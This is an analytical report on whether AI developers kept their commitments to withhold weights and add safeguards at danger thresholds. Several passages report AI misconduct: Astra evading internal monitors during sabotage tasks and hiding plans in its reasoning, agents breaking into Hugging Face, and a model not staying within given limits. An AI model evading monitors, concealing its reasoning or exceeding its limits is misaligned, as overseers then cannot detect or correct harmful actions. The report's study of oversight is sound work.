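Meta therefore looks more likely to revise or reinterpret its promise than to keep it, but the evidence is indirect. Meta could settle most of the question by publishing the model's ratings before and after safeguards, along with the results of its own attempts to retrain the model.

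## Other developers' decisions to publish or withhold weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, more than four years before any company had a safety framework. It kept the model's weights private and published them months later. Meta has since done the same with a model of its own.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

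Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and looked for misuse, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version published in August, so the final release seemed to add little. The delay was also becoming less useful, because in August two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size, built from OpenAI's description.

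OpenAI's nine-month wait to publish the full GPT-2 model is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to language models, so waiting lost it no revenue, and it had no written threshold to keep to. The harms it feared, such as spam and fake news, also build up gradually and in public, so it could watch how people used one version before publishing the next. A catastrophe may give no such warning. If a published model had a 1 per cent chance each month of contributing to a disaster, there would still be about a 91 per cent chance of nine months passing without one.

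### The delays to gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until 2025. It announced the plan in March. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the plan to demand from startups and developers who wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to compete with Chinese open models.

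Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model twice. He attributed the June delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" in OpenAI's research rather than to safety, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". In a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025), he gave a reason that applies to every open release, that once weights are out "they can't be pulled back". He set no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

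OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. During the delay, on 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High capability in biology. Its best closed system had therefore just reached the threshold at which an open release would have been very hard to justify.

### What a hostile user could make of the model

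Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers estimated the worst that somebody could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure the model as published, but an attacker can retrain it.

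Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b until it hardly ever refused. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and tested them with tools such as a web browser. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was far below the High threshold in that area.

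A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice trying to create a known biological threat. No test measures that directly, so the researchers compared the model with human experts on substitute tests. The table uses the baselines in their paper and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert or human score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
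|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile of experts) | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below |

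The retrained model also did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, it beat o3 by one point on one biology test and scored lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and it completed none of the five simulated network attacks unaided. It would have needed an estimated 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. Wallace and colleagues thought needing so many attempts would deter attackers trying to stay unnoticed on live systems, but not well-resourced attackers practising in private.

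They also found that limiting biology material in the training data had achieved less than expected. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the material from several related datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

Wallace and colleagues admitted that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training data were small and incomplete and a better-equipped attacker could give the model more elaborate tools. Their test was still much harder than counting refusals. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had published Llama 4 that April without any public assessment against its own framework.

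### What the reviewers could and couldn't see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. It received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the suggestions, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an early draft of the study, but METR wrote that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

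METR concluded that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth was for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI did not publish any. OpenAI first described its rating as a "holistic process", then told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

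These criteria mattered because so few tests separated OpenAI's models from High. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal. This suited OpenAI, because its models failed ProtocolQA. But OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated the models' scores, and wrote TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that nobody had put online. The models failed that too, so the result didn't rest on ProtocolQA alone.

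METR also pointed to a route to harm that does not require the well-funded, skilled attacker OpenAI imagined. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and publish the improved weights, which someone with far less money and skill could then download.

### Whether the threshold constrained OpenAI

OpenAI's threshold probably never came close to stopping the release of gpt-oss. The company chose to publish a model whose general ability was close to o4-mini's and below o3's, and it had already rated o3 below High. Retraining might have pushed the model up to High, but OpenAI had good reason to expect it would not. In the terms of the Alder example, the commitment was never triggered.

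OpenAI's promise to withhold weights above a danger threshold did affect its behaviour. The company spent about three weeks on further checks, paid for an attack on its own model and let outsiders criticise the method. These are the modest sacrifices that supporters of early promises predicted. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have made a large one. If the tests had put gpt-oss at High, withholding it after announcing the release would have caused the company some embarrassment, but it would have kept earning its money from closed models.

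OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This extra condition was stricter than the threshold alone, since a model below High could still have failed it. But it became easier to meet while OpenAI was working. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss three to five points ahead of R1 on average. Then two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI concluded nearly matched gpt-oss, so the same model might have failed the condition in June and passed it in August.

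The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools that it did not give the rival models, which exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. It also meant that nobody had measured the worst case for the rival models OpenAI used as its baseline.

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models adapted from gpt-oss to sort and moderate content. The releases OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and none of the descriptions mentions open weights. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as one-off events that developers cannot plan around. It proposes that laboratories seeking an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security should, in return, publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. This would give outsiders a say over each release,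 but it would also create a duty to publish that competes with any promise to withhold.

### Gemma and Grok

Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024. They draw on the same research as Gemini, its main commercial model, but are much smaller. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has at most 27 billion parameters. Google said the model's stronger science skills had prompted the company to test whether it could help people make harmful substances, and that the tests found a low risk.

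Google DeepMind wrote its thresholds with its most capable models in mind, and Gemma has stayed well below those models, so the company has had no evident need for the clause in its framework that lets it weigh the benefits of publishing weights against the risks. Gemma models are also smaller than the models Google sells, so publishing only the smaller ones would make commercial sense even without a framework. Wallace and colleagues expected this difference in size to become less reassuring, because they thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. In that case, Google would have to apply its clause to a model that developers already expected to download.

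In late 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after a US senator complained that Gemma had invented allegations about her. People who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. Defamation is a far smaller harm than the ones in safety frameworks, but Google would have no more control over downloaded copies if the harm were greater.

xAI's releases depend more on a model's age. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, and in August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, by then well behind its leading model, Grok 4. Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. A rule like this is simple, and it has been fairly safe while each old model was weaker than other models already available to download. But a model does not become less capable as it ages. A rule based on age would eventually make Grok 4 due for release as well, although it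 had exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

xAI's final framework came out in the same month as the Grok 2.5 weights. One of its main limits for deployment is that a system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That can work for a model on xAI's own machines. As a condition for publishing weights it has the flaw that Wallace and colleagues criticised, because anybody who retrains the model can raise the figure to nearly 20 in 20.

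### The Chinese developers

By August 2026 the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese. A Reuters report in The Straits Times named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the leaders, and described them as comparable in performance to the top American systems. Zhipu's GLM models belong in the same group.

None of these four companies appears to have published a threshold at which it would withhold a model's weights. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no framework in July 2026, though Zhipu had promised one at Seoul. Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments and is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. Chinese law doesn't supply one either. Özcan and colleagues explain that China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

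Chinese researchers have written thresholds, however. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also publishes models, and the consultancy Concordia AI issued a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. The four companies could adopt something similar.

The four developers have kept some models closed, apparently for commercial reasons. In 2025 Alibaba published many Qwen models but sold its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service on its own cloud. By summer 2026, Reuters counted Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, which it had said it would release at the end of July. None of the four appears to have given danger as the reason for keeping a model closed.

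The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the "global default" for open-weight AI and says they win users mainly on price, because anyone with servers can host their models and competition keeps the price near the cost of computing. A Chinese company that withheld its best model would give up the low price that attracts developers abroad. Companies in this position would provide the most informative tests of a commitment to withhold weights, but they haven't made one.

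Outsiders can at least test a published model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. They found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model from June. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. That finding could inform defenders, but if the weights were already out, it could not affect Moonshot's decision to publish them.

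### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The main simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

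| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap between release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |

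AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrower gap agrees with broader comparisons. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data and gives four to eight months for general ability.

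AISI treated the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them and they had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only cybersecurity, not biology. AISI also warned that the results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag had stayed the same, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. Kimi K3's results suggest that at least one leading open model had not caught up.

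OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity, only on its own servers. Four months later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short tasks. That doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 would rate High under OpenAI's framework, especially since it fell further behind on the longer simulation. But withholding a model's weights seems to delay the release of open-weight models with similar abilities by months. AISI regards those months as time for defenders to prepare, which is probably the most that one company's promise can achieve while others publish freely.

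### How small additions wear a threshold down

Companies that publish weights often defend a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. This argument has some merit. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, withholding another one costs attackers almost nothing, but other people lose the use of it. OpenAI suggested that open models could be especially useful in global health, where clinics may have little money and need to keep patients' data private. A rule that ignored other available models could cause a useful one to be withheld without improving safety.

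Comparing a new model's risk with that of models already available becomes a problem when every developer does it, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose that novices using only a search engine succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5 times in 100. Four developers each publish a model every three months, and each new model raises the success rate to a tenth above that of the best model already available.

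| Time | Models published | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5.0 | – |
| 6 months | 8 | 10.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 16 | 23.0 | 2.1 |
| 18 months | 24 | 49.2 | 4.5 |

Alder's rule compares a model with a search engine, and the eighth model exceeds the threshold because it more than doubles the original rate. A developer that allowed any model adding fewer than five successes per 100 would publish all 24, and novices would then succeed about half the time. These figures are invented, and real progress would be less even, but any steady series of small gains would lead to the same result.

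Small steps are also harder to measure. Alder would need about 15,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the eighth model's improvement over the seventh, by the usual statistical standard. It would need about 350 in each group to detect the eighth model's improvement over a search engine. A company that runs a trial of ordinary size and compares its model only with the previous one will nearly always find no significant difference, and can honestly report this while the total risk grows.

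Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that a series of open releases justified this way could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump. After gpt-oss was released in August 2025, the next developer could include it in the baseline for its own model. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also acknowledged that some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points, which is as large as the differences between many of the models they compared.

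Models with equal scores can also differ in how much risk they add. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller one on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs far more equipment. More people can therefore use and modify gpt-oss, which test scores don't measure. Price also affects risk. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

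The choice of baseline can make a release look even safer. If a developer counts closed models as "existing" technology, it can argue that attackers could already get similar help from them. That argument holds only to the extent that attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they used as an upper limit on what attackers could extract, but the public never had access to that version.

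OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all written fixed baselines for at least some dangers, so rivals' releases don't move those thresholds. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to keep as other developers publish. Suppose Alder keeps its rule after seven other models have brought novices to 9.7 successes per 100. It must then withhold its own model, the eighth, even though publishing would add only one more success. Alder bears the whole commercial loss, and attackers use one of the other seven. This is when a company would be most tempted to revise its rule or use an escape clause.

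The case for a fixed baseline over marginal-risk reasoning is therefore strongest when all developers adopt one. If eight developers compare their models with the same fixed baseline and withhold any that exceed the threshold, they can keep the total risk from open weights below it. If only one does so, it withholds its model and the total still passes the threshold a few weeks later. The companies with fixed baselines mostly sell access to models without publishing the weights, while the four Chinese companies, which publish many of the most capable open-weight models, have not published a threshold.

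## What happened when closed models reached their thresholds

OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was below its danger threshold, so the release showed little about what the company would do with a model above it. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each decided that some of their closed models had reached a danger threshold, or might have. These decisions show how companies apply their own rules when they have a model ready to sell, although none of them was about publishing weights.

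### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached certain thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not need the safeguards. It began preparing them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

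On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, and that applying them early would let it test and improve them.

Some of the protections deal with misuse. Programs called classifiers scan what users send and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. They are meant to stop long chains of help that could take a user through a whole project, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and planned to train new ones on imitations of the tricks they found.

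The rest protect the weights from theft, using more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are large, this slows a thief down and gives the security team time to notice. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte of weights at five megabytes a second would take more than two days. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hoped to tighten them.

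A developer cannot apply the security half of ASL-3 and also publish the weights, because publishing gives everyone what the security controls are meant to protect from theft.

The safeguards took a lot of engineering, added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs, and sometimes blocked harmless questions. But they let Anthropic sell its best model straight away.

Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, noting that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the policy also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below the threshold. If it had not shown this for Opus 4, ASL-3 was already compulsory, so the company seems to have kept its promise rather than gone beyond it. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed that promise by excluding more insiders from the potential thieves it had to guard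 against.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had not technically broken its promise to define the next level's tests by the time a model reached ASL-3. A provisional rating can let a company add safeguards while avoiding duties that begin only with a firm rating. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

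Anthropic more clearly went beyond its requirements on a different danger, the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Its policy did not require a report on this risk, because Anthropic had already decided that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research. It still finished a pilot report in October 2025 and included a review it had requested from METR (Anthropic, 2025).

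### Mythos 5 and new kinds of weapon

ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people make known weapons. Anthropic has a higher threshold for new weapons. Since the company last rewrote that threshold, on 26 May 2026, a model crosses it only if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a team would otherwise need.

On 9 June 2026, two weeks after the last change, Anthropic published a joint system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

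The two statements are compatible under the May wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a well-resourced team as one that might have millions of dollars and several people with recent doctorates from leading universities. If Mythos 5 cut such a team's work from three years to one, but the team still had to recruit a world-leading specialist to finish, the uplift would be large and the model would still be below the threshold.

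The same finding would have been much harder to dismiss under the March 2025 wording, which covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic would also have had to show that Mythos 5 was far enough below the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, it promises only to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold. The February threshold required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it depends on how much those actors could do with its help.

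Anthropic changed the wording shortly before applying it, as sceptics had predicted. But it had less reason to avoid crossing this threshold than it would have had in 2025, because it could have declared the threshold crossed and kept selling Mythos 5. It would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, work out the most likely routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It would not have had to adopt security strong enough to resist the best-equipped attackers, which Anthropic now only recommends for the whole industry.

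That supports Karnofsky's argument that companies judge their models more honestly when an unwelcome answer has milder consequences for them. Milder consequences also mean that the answer makes less difference to how safe the model is. In the terms used for Alder, Anthropic revised its promise before the test and then did not trigger the revised version. The same rules cover its later models, including Claude Opus 5.

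### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model rated High in biology, and strong security while it develops one. In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching this level and described how it was preparing.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High when it released the model in July. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Like Anthropic, it chose the stricter rating, added protections, and sold the model, which kept its promise but required only a modest sacrifice.

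OpenAI also decides what counts as keeping the promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 text, calls the High standard "super vague". It endorses many of the safeguards that OpenAI lists but says it is very unclear how sure the company must be that they work. OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One factor is how much risk other companies' models already pose, so a careless rival could affect the judgement without OpenAI using its escape clause or having to announce an exception.

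OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws. In a post published before any model had that rating, OpenAI instead defined High as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. The first condition in the post seems harder to meet than the framework's definition and the second easier, so OpenAI could have argued either way about a borderline model.

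OpenAI chose the stricter rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and applied safeguards against misuse. Its dispute with The Midas Project was about a second set of safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from acting against its developers. The framework's table lists these as required for any model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. OpenAI told Nolan that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

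That condition appears in the column where OpenAI describes the danger that a model with both abilities might escape its controls, not in the table's list of requirements. A reader could treat that column as the reason for the rule or as a limit on when the rule applies. The first reading is more natural, because OpenAI listed the safeguards without any condition. OpenAI therefore appears to have reinterpreted the text on misalignment, though it kept its promise on misuse.

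### What OpenAI found in Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the two ways in which a model can meet the threshold:

- It can find flaws of all severities that nobody knew about, in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them without human help.
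- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model solved every task in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the software Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

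Experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI gave the model the higher rating, though it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. It had made that rating easier to reach in April 2025, when it rewrote its framework. The first condition in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever do. The 2025 rewrite loosened several promises but tightened this one, and sixteen months later the new wording applied to one of OpenAI's own models.

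### What was supposed to happen at Critical

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's framework still had no Critical standard when the company raised the possibility on 7 August. On 18 August OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the document (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In the meantime it paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as required by the framework, but read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop.

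OpenAI could defend its conduct in two ways. First, until 1 September it had said only that it could not rule out Critical, and the order to halt applies to a model that has reached it. Second, by then it had specified the safeguards it needed, which must reliably stop attackers from using Astra for the most dangerous kinds of hacking and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Both arguments fit the text, but together they mean that the halt never took effect, because it did not apply before 1 September and OpenAI considered its condition met on the day it began to apply.

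The new standard sets no figure for how reliable the safeguards must be, and OpenAI judged that Astra met the standard on the day it published it. OpenAI reinterpreted its specific promise but kept the framework's more general one, that a Critical model would have adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. It slowed down and strengthened the controls on its internal work.

OpenAI released Astra to many customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI allowed defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but blocked the writing of attacks. A small group of testers could do advanced security work first, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak.

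Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in 12, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating plans there. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI considered Astra better behaved overall, but one of the safeguards the company relied on had become weaker.

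### The threshold and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company's tests in August pointed to a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company tightened its rules for training and testing because of the attack, then added more because of Astra. The table sorts OpenAI's main actions by what seems to have prompted them.

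| Action | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The attack |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release for two weeks | The attack, by its later account |
| Monitored all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | The attack |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the tighter security rules | The threshold |
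| Monitored everything Astra did with tools inside the company | The threshold |
| Held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited advanced hacking functions to a small group | The threshold |
| Began rewriting the framework | Both |

The causes are hard to separate completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both as reasons for slowing down, but two weeks later the company linked the training pause to the attack alone. Much of the most expensive caution was therefore a response to something that had already gone wrong, and OpenAI might have taken the same steps without any written threshold. Reporters and politicians were also watching the company closely by then.

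Because of its threshold, OpenAI announced a danger before anyone outside the company could have known about it, and put Astra under stricter rules than its other models. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so equal skill in a Claude model would not by itself trigger anything in the policy. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as swapping roles, with OpenAI slowing down while Anthropic insisted that its commitment to safe development had not changed.

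OpenAI did not give a total cost for these measures, but it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring took about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff, who were supposed to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also told Axios (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026) that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

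### The release that OpenAI called off

Later that month OpenAI went further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to withholding a model. The framework supports the decision if GPT-6.1 Astra was at Critical, as a successor to Astra presumably would be. OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model this capable might cause harm without anyone misusing it. The framework suggests several ways to show that the danger is under control, including showing that the model follows instructions reliably and that monitors catch it when it does not. OpenAI could have tried to rely on monitoring but seems to have decided that this was not enough.

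The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what could happen when a model ignored its limits, so the written rule was again not the only pressure on OpenAI. The company also had other models to sell. By 4 November it had released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. On 29 September it had added a section to Astra's system card on dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Shelving one model meant giving up a launch, but OpenAI could keep earning money from that model's predecessor.

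### Who decides which side of the line a model is on

Critics objected to this arrangement before most of these cases arose. In March 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattacks and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next. On this view, a company with vague thresholds can put a model on whichever side suits it. They also argued that a company's plans for a model near an intolerable threshold had to include refusing to release it.

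Companies can reply that they have often chosen the stricter rating when the evidence was open to argument, as they did for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. That would be unlikely if they always rated their models to suit themselves.

However, in most of these cases the company already had the safeguards, so the stricter rating did not stop it from selling the model. Companies were less strict when they lacked the safeguards or would have found them burdensome. OpenAI left out the protections against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below a threshold for AI research although it was struggling to rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Mythos 5 fits this pattern less well, because crossing its threshold would have imposed fairly little burden.

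This pattern would appear if companies adjusted their ratings to suit their preparations, but it would also appear if early commitments worked as intended and companies built safeguards before they needed them. Cases where a dangerous model arrives before the safeguards are ready can help distinguish the two explanations, and Astra is the only clear example here. OpenAI admitted within a day that the model might be Critical, while its safeguards were still incomplete, and accepted several weeks of delay. That is good evidence for supporters of early thresholds. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI did not give the model the formal rating, which would have brought the order to halt into force, until the company was ready to release it.

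### Why closed models are the easier test

The table lists each outcome and how much of the response a developer could have used if it had wanted to publish the same model's weights.

| Case | Main cost | Outcome | What an open-weight developer could have copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Classifiers, security work, some harmless questions blocked | Kept, after a narrower rule on insiders | Only the model's own refusals |
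| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Safeguards before launch | Kept | Only the model's own refusals |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse | Kept on misuse, apparently reinterpreted on misalignment | Only the model's own refusals |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | None from the threshold for new weapons | Revised, then not triggered | The same judgement about the threshold |
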